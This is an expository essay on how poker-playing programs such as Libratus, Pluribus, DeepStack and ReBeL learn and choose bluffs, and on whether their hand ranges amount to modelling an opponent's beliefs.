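Later versions also sample the players' actions. In the version that Brown and Sandholm used for Pluribus, the program plays out a hand, then reviews each of one player's decisions. Because it knows every player's strategy, it can calculate how much better or worse the other actions would have done. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, both Libratus and Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR to compute their blueprint strategies, which are worked out before play begins and cover a simplified version of the whole game.

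Brown and Sandholm also gave later rounds more weight during the early part of training. In ordinary CFR, the influence of the first, random round shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. Weighting each round by its number makes that influence shrink in proportion to 2/(T(T + 1)), so the program recovers from its early mistakes much sooner.

### Nothing in the algorithm refers to bluffing

CFR needs only the legal actions in each situation, the probability of each deal, and the payoff at the end of each hand. Neller and Lanctot print a complete program for Kuhn poker, in which the cards are the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the two actions are "pass" and "bet". A few lines calculate who wins and how many chips. The program then shuffles the cards and updates its regrets a million times.

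The program uses the same formula to update a bet with the lowest card and a bet with the highest. These are the same action in different information sets, and the program does not sort them into bluffs and value bets. A person who reads the finished strategy can see that the second player bets the lowest card about a third of the time after a check, and can call those bets bluffs.

People still affect the outcome by picking the game, deciding that chips are what counts and, in a large game, choosing which hands to group together. But the system learns to bluff from the payoffs, without being told to bet weak hands or shown examples of human bluffs.

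### Simpler learners

CFR is proven to converge towards equilibrium, so it must learn to bluff in a game whose equilibrium requires bluffing. Two experiments tested whether learning algorithms without such a proof would also bluff.

In the first of Guazzini and Vilone's two models, four players each receive a random number as a hand and may raise, call or fold. Each player starts out equally likely to take each action. After each hand, the player makes its last action more likely if it won chips and less likely if it lost them, and a learning factor between 0 and 1 sets the size of the change. Each experiment consisted of 20 games of 2,000 hands. The players learned to raise more often with better hands. Guazzini and Vilone expected the chance of raising with a middling hand to fall steadily as the pot grew, and took departures from this pattern as signs of bluffing. This is weak evidence,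 since an irregular pattern of raises with middling hands can have other causes and is not the same as betting a hand that cannot win a showdown.

The second model is a clearer test. Two players each put one coin in the pot, draw different cards numbered from 0 to 24, and decide at the same time whether to call or fold. If both call, each adds a coin and the higher card wins. If only one calls, that player takes the pot. Card 0 can never win a showdown, so calling with it is a bluff. After 10,000 hands, averaged over at least 10,000 runs, both players still sometimes called with card 0. When their learning factors differed, the player with the higher factor bluffed more and won money.

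This game has an equilibrium with no bluffs. If both players call with their 12 highest cards and fold the rest, neither can gain by changing strategy. Calling with card 0 breaks even only if the other player folds half the time. The payoffs therefore do not support Guazzini and Vilone's conclusion that bluffing necessarily emerges as a rational strategy.

The bluffs may come largely from the learning rule. When a player with a learning factor of 0.5 loses after calling with a card, the probability of calling with it next time halves but never reaches zero. The number of coins won or lost doesn't affect this change. The player who bluffed more may have won simply because the other folded too often. In the four-player model, by contrast, a player with a lower learning factor than the others played the most daringly and often lost the most.

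### CFR against a deep Q-network

In the second experiment, *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compared CFR with a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN is a neural network that learns from experience to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration during training. Unlike CFR, it keeps no regret totals or average strategy, and it isn't designed to find an equilibrium.

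Leduc hold'em is a small poker game in which each player has one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card, and a second round follows. A pair beats any single card. The game usually uses six cards, but Začiragić and colleagues used a full 52-card deck. The two programs trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000, in which the researchers counted bluffs in two ways.

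- The first method counted any raise with an unpaired card below a ten.
- The second compared the hand with the other hands that the program had raised with in similar situations. A raise counted if the hand was clearly weaker than usual and raising paid better than checking or calling.

Both programs bluffed, and CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN by either method. Their success rates were close. By the first method, the opponent folded immediately to 36% of CFR's bluffs and 34% of DQN's. By the second, it folded immediately to 37% of CFR's and 39% of DQN's. Začiragić and colleagues suggest that bluffing "is an essential aspect of the game, not of the algorithm".

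The DQN result supports this up to a point. A learner that only estimates rewards will raise with a weak hand if such raises have earned high rewards. This is closer to exploitative bluffing than to equilibrium bluffing, because the estimates come from games against one opponent. Like von Neumann's bluffer, a DQN that has finished exploring does not need to randomise. Some of its raises could also be mistakes, especially because the opponent kept changing while the DQN learned.

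The experiment is weaker evidence about CFR. Začiragić and colleagues changed the algorithm to train against the DQN instead of a copy of itself, and they report that the training was too short to guarantee equilibrium play. Some of CFR's bluffs may therefore have exploited the DQN's weaknesses. Because the two programs trained together, the DQN learned to bluff against an opponent that was also bluffing. The experiment does not show whether a DQN would bluff as much against a different opponent.

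### The trouble with counting bluffs

In the one-bet game, every weak hand loses a showdown, so any bet with one is clearly a bluff. In most poker hands, it is less clear whether a bet is a bluff. A player who raises before the last card may have a poor hand that could still improve. Poker players call this kind of raise a semi-bluff, and it can win even if no one folds.

The results of the first method of Začiragić and colleagues depend heavily on the cutoff for a weak hand. Before the shared card appears, the method counts any card below a ten as weak, which covers eight of the thirteen ranks, or about 62% of all hands. This includes a nine, even though on rank alone it beats 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could hold and loses to only 20. Many players would consider a raise with a nine a modest value bet.

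The choice of limit also affects how the programs compare. CFR's bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines under the first method, just below the limit, while DQN's peaked at fours and fives. Moving the limit down to seven would remove the cards on which CFR bluffed most, but not those on which DQN did. The second method has no fixed limit, but it depends on other settings. A hand had to be at least half a standard deviation below the average for that kind of raise, and if more than 70% of raises in a situation were with pairs, every raise without a pair counted as misleading. The method also used the payoffs from the games instead of true expected values. CFR's bluffs peaked at fives, sixes and sevens under this method.

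## How Libratus and Pluribus choose a bluff during play

Even with sampling, CFR cannot solve all of no-limit hold'em, so before a match Libratus and Pluribus use it to compute a blueprint strategy for a simplified version of the game. During a hand, they use it again to compute a more detailed strategy for the situation the players have reached. Libratus normally follows its blueprint for the first two betting rounds, and Pluribus follows its blueprint for the first, so most bluffs after that come from the strategies computed during the hand.

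Researchers measure how well a program does in milli-big-blinds (mbb), or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. A player who wins 50 mbb per hand gains an average of 5 big blinds every 100 hands. A heads-up player who always folds loses 750 mbb per hand, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes.

### Libratus's simplified game

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes three modules in Libratus. The first shrinks the game and solves the smaller version.

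The module shrinks the game in two ways. A player with $20,000 may bet any whole number of dollars, but a bet of $101 hardly differs from a bet of $100, so the module allows only some sizes. Most are simple fractions or multiples of the pot that the best earlier programs had often used. The module also groups similar hands and treats each group as one hand. It keeps every hand separate in the first two betting rounds, then sorts 55 million possible card combinations into 2.5 million groups in the third round and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, report that the two steps together cut the game from 10^161 decision points to 10^12.

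Monte Carlo CFR then computes the blueprint. In roughly the second half of the run, it usually skips actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times as fast.

The blueprint uses the same strategy for every hand in a group, even when one hand is an ideal bluff and another should check. Libratus avoids this problem by never playing the blueprint in the last two rounds, where it uses the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand is worth.

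### Solving the rest of the hand

When the third round begins, the second module computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand, which researchers call a subgame. The module treats each possible hand separately and allows many bet sizes. It solves for every hand Libratus could hold, weighted by how often Libratus's own strategy would have reached this point with it. The solution therefore includes a betting frequency for each of these hands, including the best ones to bluff with.

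Earlier programs did this by assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint, a method researchers call unsafe subgame solving. In the one-bet game, suppose the program faces a bet and assumes that one bet in three is a bluff. Calling and folding then win the same amount on average, so "always fold" is as good a solution as any other. But a bettor who discovered that the program always folds would bluff with every weak hand and average 1 chip instead of 0.75.

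Libratus mostly uses a safe method, which gives the opponent an extra choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or take a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. CFR then looks for a strategy that makes playing on no better than the payment, whatever hand the opponent holds.

In the one-bet game, the payments after a bet would be 1.5 chips for a strong hand and 0 for a weak one. If the program calls with probability c, a strong hand wins 1 + c chips by playing on and a weak hand wins 1 − 2c. The strong hand wins no more than its payment only if c is at most 1/2, and the weak hand only if c is at least 1/2, so the program must call exactly half the time.

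The payments are estimates and may be slightly wrong. Brown and Sandholm prove that if each is off by at most Δ, the final strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that changing play within the subgames could achieve. For each opposing hand, their method takes the payment minus what the hand can win by playing on, and it makes the smallest of these differences as large as possible. If the payment for a strong hand in the one-bet game were 1.4 instead of 1.5, the program would call 47% of the time. A bettor who bluffed with every weak hand could then gain an extra 0.017 chips a hand, well under the theorem's limit of 0.2.

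Older safe methods used upper limits instead of estimates. They guaranteed that the new strategy would be no more exploitable than the blueprint, but in practice they played too cautiously. Libratus uses estimates, which may make it slightly more exploitable but improve its play. It also guards less against hands that an opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake, such as a seven-two that the opponent should have folded at once.

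The guarantee has a gap, which Brown and Sandholm mention in a note. When Libratus first reaches the third round, it uses the unsafe method once, because that method often works well and needs less preparation. It then uses the safe method for the rest of the hand.

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on three smaller forms of hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives the exploitability in mbb.

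| Game | No subgame solving | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two betting rounds, small version | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Two betting rounds, large version | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three betting rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

The unsafe method did best in one game, but in another it was almost ten times worse than not solving the subgame. The safe method reduced exploitability by more than a factor of four every time.

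Libratus solves a new subgame whenever the opponent bets, using the exact size of the bet. Earlier programs rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size they knew. In a small test game, rounding left a program exploitable for 1,465 mbb (thousandths of a big blind), while solving a new subgame reduced this to 119. Libratus also raises or lowers all its bet sizes in a subgame by a random amount of up to 8%, so that opponents have to keep adapting to new ones.

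These computations made a large difference in the full game. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 mbb, with a 95% margin of error of 15. With subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 mbb, with a margin of 28. Brown and Sandholm also tried removing low-probability actions from the blueprint's last two rounds, which turned its narrow loss into a narrow win. But this makes a program more predictable, which an adaptive opponent could exploit, so the full version of Libratus did not do it in those rounds.

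### Overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus follows the blueprint and still rounds unfamiliar bet sizes. The third module reduced the resulting errors during the 2017 match. Each day it chose three bet sizes, based on how often the human players had used them in the first round and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight and added those that were ready by morning.

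The humans' attempts to find weaknesses showed which parts of the strategy Libratus's self-improvement module should work on. The module added new responses that were meant to hold up against any opponent. It did not estimate how often each player folded and then bluff more against those who folded too much.

One type of repair came closer to exploiting opponents, because it assumed they would use only the newly added bet size. Libratus used it only against opponents who chose that size most of the time.

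### How Pluribus looks ahead

Libratus solves each subgame to the end of the hand. Doing this with six players would take far too much computation, so Pluribus looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Chess programs also do this, and they assign a single value to each position where the search stops.

In poker, a search that assigns a single value to each position where it stops can fail to find the right bluffing frequency. Suppose the bettor in the one-bet game searches only as far as her own bet and assumes that her opponent will call half the time. She then averages 0.75 chips whether she bluffs with none, half or all of her weak hands, so the search can't single out the equilibrium frequency. An opponent could exploit her if she always or never bluffed.

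Pluribus deals with this by letting every player choose among four ways to play the rest of the hand from the point where the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. If the opponent in the one-bet game could switch between calling 40% and 60% of the time, he would choose 40% against a bettor who never bluffed and 60% against one who always bluffed. The bettor would average 0.70 in both cases. If she bluffed with half of her weak hands, she would still average 0.75, so the search now chooses this balanced strategy.

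The rest of Pluribus works much like Libratus. Brown and Sandholm trained its blueprint through self-play with six copies of the program, using no records of human or computer play. Each decision allows between 1 and 14 bet sizes. In the first round, Pluribus follows the blueprint. If a bet differs slightly from the sizes in the blueprint, Pluribus rounds it, and if the difference is large, it starts a search. After the first round, it always searches.

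When Pluribus searches for its next action, it first calculates how likely it would have been to reach this point with each hand it could hold. It then computes a mixed strategy for all of those hands and picks an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand it actually has. It can therefore bluff with a weak hand on one occasion and fold the same hand on another.

Pluribus used far less computing than Libratus. Libratus used about 25 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Brown and Sandholm used about 13 million of these for experiments and evaluation, and about 6 million for the initial abstraction and blueprint. Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours, or eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, Libratus ran on 1,400 cores and Pluribus on 28, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Against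 copies of itself, Pluribus averaged 20 seconds a hand, about half as long as professionals usually take.

### An all-in bet with a six-high hand

A web page called *Pluribus Poker* (2022) describes a bluff from hands the developers posted online. The page is an unsigned repost of a poker column, so it is a weaker source than the developers' own papers.

Each of the six players had $10,000, and the blinds were $50 and $100. The first player to act raised to $225. Pluribus acted next and called with a five and a six of the same suit. Both blinds also called, which made the pot $900. After the first three shared cards were dealt, the blinds checked and the first player bet $300. Pluribus had nothing yet, but further cards could give it a straight or a flush. It bet its remaining $9,775, more than eight times the pot. Everyone else folded, and Pluribus won the $1,200 pot.

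The method that Brown and Sandholm describe implies the following steps.

1. Facing the raise to $225, Pluribus looked up its hand in the blueprint, which gave probabilities for folding, calling and raising. The random choice came out as a call. If the blueprint did not include a raise to $225, the program first rounded it or ran a search.
2. When the shared cards appeared, it weighted every hand it could hold by how often it would have played that hand this way.
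3. After the $300 bet, it searched several moves ahead, with each player free to choose among the four ways of continuing. The result was a set of probabilities for folding, calling and each size of raise, for every hand in its range.
4. It took the probabilities for the hand it actually held and chose at random. The choice was to go all in.

None of these steps requires the program to decide that it wants to bluff. One hand is not enough to tell whether the all-in bet was the program's usual choice with these cards or a rare one.

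This was a semi-bluff, since Pluribus could still have won after a call. With no chance of winning if called, the bet would have broken even only if everyone folded 89% of the time ($9,775 risked to win $1,200). The chance of improving lowers this figure, to 57% if Pluribus won 40% of the time when one player called.

The columnist was shocked by the size of the bet and would have raised to about $1,400. He considered whether going all in avoids difficult decisions later in the hand. He also wondered how anyone could balance such a large bet with strong hands. In the one-bet game, balancing a bet of this size would require only slightly more strong hands than bluffs. But a hand against three opponents with more cards to come is much more complicated, and the column's explanations are guesses.

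### The matches against professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. It beat each of them and won 17,640 big blinds in total, an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better they did than the worst of the four.

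Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce a result this good in about 2 of 10,000 such matches. The calculation assumes the hands were independent, which is only approximately true because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin was very large. Two years earlier, Claudico had lost to professionals by more than 90 mbb over 80,000 hands, a result that *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes as on the very edge of statistical significance.

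Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy played five humans at a time, drawn from 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and divided $50,000 according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could learn how particular opponents played. In the second format, one human played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The copies could not collude, because they had no information about their opponents' identities and did not adapt to them.

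| Match | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four specialists | 120,000 | 147 | not given | 0.0002 |
| Pluribus against five humans at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not given |

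Pluribus's combined win rate against Elias and Ferguson was 32 mbb, with a standard error of 15. Facebook AI (2019) added the match with Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world. He lost by a small margin, which could easily have been bad luck.

The evidence for Pluribus is much weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Its win rate of 48 mbb against five humans is less than two standard errors above zero, and an ordinary 95% interval would just include zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, so they checked only whether the program was winning.

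The figure is also adjusted for luck. A method called AIVAT subtracts the estimated value of good or bad luck, such as when the program is dealt a very strong hand. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that Pluribus lost chips in this match before the adjustment, but this does not mean that the adjustment created a false win. Facebook AI says that AIVAT does not bias the result and gives the same precision with about a tenth of the hands. Without it, the standard error would therefore have been about 79 mbb, and a program that really wins 48 mbb would show a loss over 10,000 hands roughly one time in four.

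*Playing the Player* also objects that the humans in the Libratus match did not risk their own money and that the developers did not release the hand records. Prize money gave the players a reason to try hard, but without the records, outside researchers cannot check how Libratus bluffed.

### How the programs' bluffing looked to professionals

The professionals often mentioned the size of Pluribus's bets. Michael Gagliano, who played in the five-human format, told Carnegie Mellon University that the program made several plays that humans "simply are not making at all", especially in its bet sizing. According to Quartz, Elias said Pluribus bet and bluffed big, and that he was trying to do this more himself. He also told The Washington Post, in remarks the Daily Herald printed, that he could not find a pattern in its bets.

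Pluribus also made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals did. A player makes a donk bet by calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next, which most experienced players regard as a mistake. During self-play, Pluribus tried limping, or entering a hand by just calling the big blind, but gradually gave this up except from the small blind, in line with the usual human advice.

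Ferguson found it hard to work out what Pluribus held and praised its thin value bets, which are bets with hands only slightly better than those likely to call. These bets rely on calls from fairly weak hands, and bluffing encourages such calls.

While testing an earlier version of Pluribus in spring 2019, Elias found weaknesses, including what he considered too many bluffs. The researchers took suggestions from him and other players, then modified and retrained the program. Elias said he could no longer find any holes in the later version. Cade Metz reported this in The New York Times that July, and Portside reprinted the article as *Hold ’Em or Fold ’Em?*.

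This complicates the claim that Pluribus learned without human help. It trained on no hands played by humans, but human criticism helped the researchers decide when and how to change the program. Metz does not report which changes they made, or whether any directly affected bluffing. The episode also shows that self-play in a simplified six-player game does not automatically produce good bluffing frequencies. A flaw in the simplification or in the search could make a program bluff too often, even if it is trained only to win chips.

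The 10,000 hands from the five-human match are public, and *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* includes them in a standard format. The records show all the private cards, even those of players who folded. *Poker Hand History File Format Specification* includes a hand in which Pluribus folds a pair of twos before the flop (the first three shared cards). A human with the ace and seven of hearts then bets $250 and later $750, hoping for a flush. An opponent with a pair of jacks calls both bets, the flush never comes, and the human loses $1,225. Only the bettor could have known at the time that these bets were semi-bluffs.

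Researchers could use such records to measure how often Pluribus bluffed and how often it succeeded, but no one seems to have published such a count. They would need to separate bluffs from semi-bluffs and modest value bets. They might also need to correct some names, because *Rational AI* (2021), which uses the records to compare human and computer play, suggests that some players may be mislabelled. An informal analysis in *Pluribus Poker*, which covers only opening raises, found that Pluribus opened with much the same hands that popular poker-training products recommend. About half of its opening raises were to two big blinds, and most of the others were slightly larger.

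### Why "equilibrium bluff" fits Libratus better

Neither program tries to find out whether a particular opponent folds too often. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less than Elias partly because he tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations. An exploitative bluffer who noticed this would have bluffed him more, but Pluribus kept the same strategy against both players.

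Libratus's bluffs are close to equilibrium bluffs in the strict sense. CFR's guarantee covers heads-up play, and the safe form of subgame solving limits how much more exploitable later play can become. The bluffs are only approximate because Libratus simplifies the game before solving it, estimates the values of hands and uses the unsafe method once in a hand.

Pluribus uses similar algorithms, but CFR is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium with six players. Other methods of computing one are also impractical. Brown and Sandholm note that with more than two players, even the best complete algorithm can handle only games with a handful of strategies per player. As in the Lemonade Stand Game, Pluribus could still lose on average even if it played an exact equilibrium.

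Pluribus bluffs at frequencies that worked well against copies of itself and then held up against professionals. Its bluffs are neither exploitative nor, strictly speaking, equilibrium bluffs. No theorem rules out that five opponents who knew these frequencies could use them to win Pluribus's chips.

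## What the programs represent about their opponents

People often say that poker programs bluff without modelling what their opponents believe. This could mean several things, because a program might represent any of the following:

- a particular opponent's habits, such as how often they fold
- the hands the opponent may hold
- what an observer who knows the program's strategy would infer about the program's own hand
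- the aim that this inference be false

A human bluffer may have all four in mind. The table shows which of them play a part when each program chooses an action.

| Program | Opponent's habits | Opponent's possible hands | Observer's inference | Aim of a false inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Hardly | Partly | Yes, usually from the third betting round | No |
| Pluribus | No | Yes, when it searches | Yes, when it searches | No |
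| DeepStack | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| ReBeL | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### A particular opponent's habits

Pluribus plays a fixed strategy. Brown and Sandholm point out that a program that tries to exploit its opponents risks being exploited in return, and that existing methods of exploitation require too many hands to compete with humans outside small games. DeepStack's strategy is also fixed. It recalculates its betting probabilities for each decision, but the result is the same in the same situation whoever the opponent is.

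Libratus repaired gaps in its own strategy overnight, and Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit its opponents. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm says this is "in stark contrast" to earlier learning programs, which usually looked for an opponent's weaknesses.

Modelling an opponent's habits takes a different kind of calculation. Suppose the bettor in the one-bet game thinks her opponent calls either 40% or 60% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. She bets ten times, and he calls three and folds seven. A player who calls 40% of the time is about five times as likely to produce this record as one who calls 60%. The probability that his rate is 40% therefore rises from 50% to about 84%, and her overall estimate of his calling rate is 43%. At that rate, a bluff wins about 0.13 chips on average, so she should bet every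 weak hand.

In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) built programs that apply this method to whole poker strategies. Each program starts with a probability distribution over the strategies an opponent might use and updates it after every hand. If a hand ends in a fold, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program adds up the probabilities for every hand the opponent could have held. The program then plays a best response to the whole distribution, to the most probable strategy, or to one strategy drawn at random from the distribution.

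In six-card Leduc hold'em, all three versions did well within 200 hands, winning more than an equilibrium strategy but less than a perfect response to the opponent. But the opponents' strategies came from the same distribution that the programs started with. Southey and colleagues call this the best possible scenario for their method.

Texas hold'em has too many situations to make a separate estimate for each, so for the limit version the researchers described each opponent with ten numbers. Five describe the opponent's play, including how often they bluff compared with the equilibrium frequency. The other five describe the opponent's model of how the program plays. The program therefore represents something a particular opponent thinks about its style of play, though not about its cards. It won about as much as Vexbot, an earlier program that kept statistics on its opponents.

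Opponent models can also be inaccurate. Southey and colleagues found that Vexbot's statistics could imply that an opponent always had a winning hand. Vexbot then folded so often that it never saw the opponent's cards, which would have corrected the mistake. Southey and colleagues' own programs assume that the opponent's strategy never changes. They left modelling opponents who learn, and "effectively deceiving them", for later work.

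Exploiting opponents remains an active research problem. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that it may matter even more than finding an equilibrium, because equilibrium has no compelling justification outside two-player zero-sum games. They give the first exact method for responding to a probability distribution over an opponent's strategies in one class of games with hidden information. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023) instead uses the language model GPT-4 to reason about the opponent's perspective as it plans.

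### The hands the opponent may hold

DeepStack beat professionals without having to track what they were likely to hold. It computes a new strategy for every decision and keeps only two lists of numbers in between, its own range and the opponent's counterfactual values. The counterfactual values estimate how much the opponent could win from that point with each possible hand.

Moravčík and colleagues give three rules for updating these lists.

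1. After DeepStack acts, it updates its own range and replaces the opponent's values with those it has just computed for the action it chose.
2. After the dealer turns up a shared card, it removes impossible hands from its range and uses the values it has computed for that card.
3. After the opponent acts, it changes nothing.

The third rule works because of how DeepStack solves the rest of the hand. As in Libratus's safe method, the opponent can play on with each hand or take that hand's stored value as a payment. Only some hands are worth playing on with, so the solution produces a range that a strong player might have, regardless of how the actual opponent has played. In the one-bet game, the payments alone determined how often the program should call, without any estimate of how many bets were bluffs.

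In practice, DeepStack also estimates the opponent's range to save time, using its own solution from the previous betting round. For its first decision in a new round, it gives 90% of the weight to this estimate and 10% to a range in which every hand is equally likely. If the opponent has already acted in the new round, DeepStack uses the estimate in a way that preserves its theoretical guarantee. Otherwise, it uses a faster method that loses the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

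DeepStack also needs both ranges when it looks ahead. It stops searching after a limited number of moves and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth from there. The network's inputs are the pot size, the shared cards and both players' ranges. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million random situations, including random ranges, so that the networks could evaluate unusual ranges.

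DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. After an adjustment for luck, it won 486 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed all 3,000 of their hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

### What an observer would infer about the program's hand

A program's own range is the set of hands it could have from an opponent's point of view, given its bets, with a probability for each hand. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities by multiplying each hand's probability before the bets by the chance of making those bets with it, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

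A program playing first in Kuhn poker can use the equilibrium strategy that bets a quarter of its jacks, no queens and three quarters of its kings.

| Card | Probability before acting | Chance of betting | Probability after a bet | Probability after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Queen | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| King | 1/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 |

The program bets a third of the time overall, so the probability that it has the jack when it bets is (1/3 × 1/4) ÷ 1/3, or 1/4. An opponent with the queen would calculate the same probability, while an opponent with the king would know that the program has the jack.

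The program does not use its actual card in this calculation. If it bluffs with a jack, it stores both the jack and a range in which a jack has a probability of one in four. It needs this range to work out how a well-informed opponent could respond.

Researchers test poker programs with a method called local best response, which has full access to a program's betting probabilities. It calculates the program's range at each point and chooses the best reply from a limited set, assuming that nobody will bet again. Moravčík and colleagues used it to show that earlier programs could lose more than three big blinds a hand. Against DeepStack, the same method lost at least 0.35 big blinds a hand.

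During training, CFR calculates the opponent's regret for calling by weighting the bettor's strong and weak hands according to how often she currently bets each. The copy of the program playing the opponent therefore adjusts as if it had inferred how many of her bets are bluffs. But the blueprint stores only the resulting betting frequencies, so when Libratus bluffs in the first betting round by looking up a probability, it usually does not calculate anyone's beliefs.

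### ReBeL's public belief state

ReBeL makes these probabilities part of the position it evaluates. To explain how, Brown and colleagues describe a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise, and then a version in which the players can't see their own cards. On each turn in that version, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card. A referee looks at the player's real card and chooses an action using the probabilities announced for that card.

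Both players can now use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card. As in chess, neither has any private information. A position, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each of the three actions with each of the 52 cards.

The two versions are strategically identical if the players' strategies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the strategies, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. One argument for this assumption, which Brown and colleagues mention, is that an opponent who played repeatedly would eventually work out a player's strategy.

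A position has no definite value without these probabilities. In the one-bet game, an opponent who calls a bet loses 1 chip on average if the bettor never bluffs, but wins half a chip on average if she bets every weak hand. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a network for evaluating such games must take both players' distributions as input. Giving it one player's private card instead would not work, because the other player cannot base a strategy on a card they cannot see.

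ReBeL learns to evaluate public belief states through self-play, so it trains on ranges that arise in its own games. In a shortened form of hold'em, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. In the full heads-up game, ReBeL won 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus. The standard error was 69, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but the size of ReBeL's advantage is uncertain.

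Kim did not announce his strategy, so ReBeL could not compute the true public belief state. Assuming that he followed a computed equilibrium would have repeated the unsafe method, which Brown and colleagues show can fail because of a tiny error. In the version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes, a computed strategy for the first player might choose rock 40.01% of the time instead of exactly 40%. A second player who relied on this might always play paper, and would then lose every round to a first player who always chose scissors.

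ReBeL avoids this by choosing a random round of its search and assuming that everyone plays the strategy from that round. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network, ReBeL's play then approximates an equilibrium on average. ReBeL therefore calculated Kim's range from one of its own strategies, without estimating how he actually played or what he thought about ReBeL's cards.

### The aim that the inference be false

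None of these programs is rewarded for changing an opponent's beliefs. In self-play, the only reward is chips, and ReBeL uses the public belief state to predict how many chips a player will win.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built agents that do have a goal of misleading other players. In their game, a blue team tries to rescue a general, a red player tries to kill him, and a neutral green player harvests trees. Blue players cannot see who belongs to which team. The researchers gave red a bonus for misleading the others about its role, in addition to the reward for winning.

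To calculate the bonus, red predicts what each other player thinks red would do in each role, and how likely that player considers each role. This is second-order theory of mind, meaning that red models another player's beliefs about red. The bonus for an action is −log ρ, where

ρ = probability of the action in the true role / average probability over all roles.

The average weights each role by how likely the other player thinks it is. If an action makes the true role seem less likely, ρ is below 1 and the bonus is positive.

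The same formula applies to the Kuhn example, with cards in place of roles. A bet with a jack would receive a bonus of 0.29, because it lowers the probability of a jack from 1/3 to 1/4. A bet with a king would receive a penalty of 0.81, while a check with a king would receive a bonus of 0.98. The formula would therefore encourage both bluffing and slow-playing. But in equilibrium, betting either card wins as many chips on average as checking it, so the payoffs give CFR no basis for favoring the more misleading action.

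The bonus for red lowered the average probability that blue players gave to other players' true roles from 0.707 to 0.617. Blue players who knew only their own role and the size of each team would have averaged 0.659, so watching the deceptive red players left them worse informed than not watching. The uncertainty was large, though, and the 95% intervals for the two trained groups overlap.

Red's average score rose only from −8.71 to −7.21. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Green became more deceptive even without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that green was avoiding attacks from blue, because red had learned to imitate green.

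A reward can also encourage a player to make others' beliefs more accurate. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) rewards an agent when its action brings another player's belief about its private information closer to the truth. In the bidding stage of contract bridge, this helps partners tell each other about their cards.

### Is a range a model of another mind?

One could object that a program with a range already has a simple model of its opponent's mind. The range contains the probabilities that a rational opponent would assign to the program's possible hands, and the program uses them to decide what to do. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) places Bayesian reasoning of this kind "at the very core" of theory of mind. Von Neumann also thought his theory of games was about "asking yourself what is the other man going to think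 I mean to do".

Research on cooperation also offers a close parallel. In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021), each agent estimates what its partners believe about its private information. One distribution is enough, because rational partners who see the same actions all update their beliefs the same way. If this counts as theory of mind, a poker program's range seems to count too.

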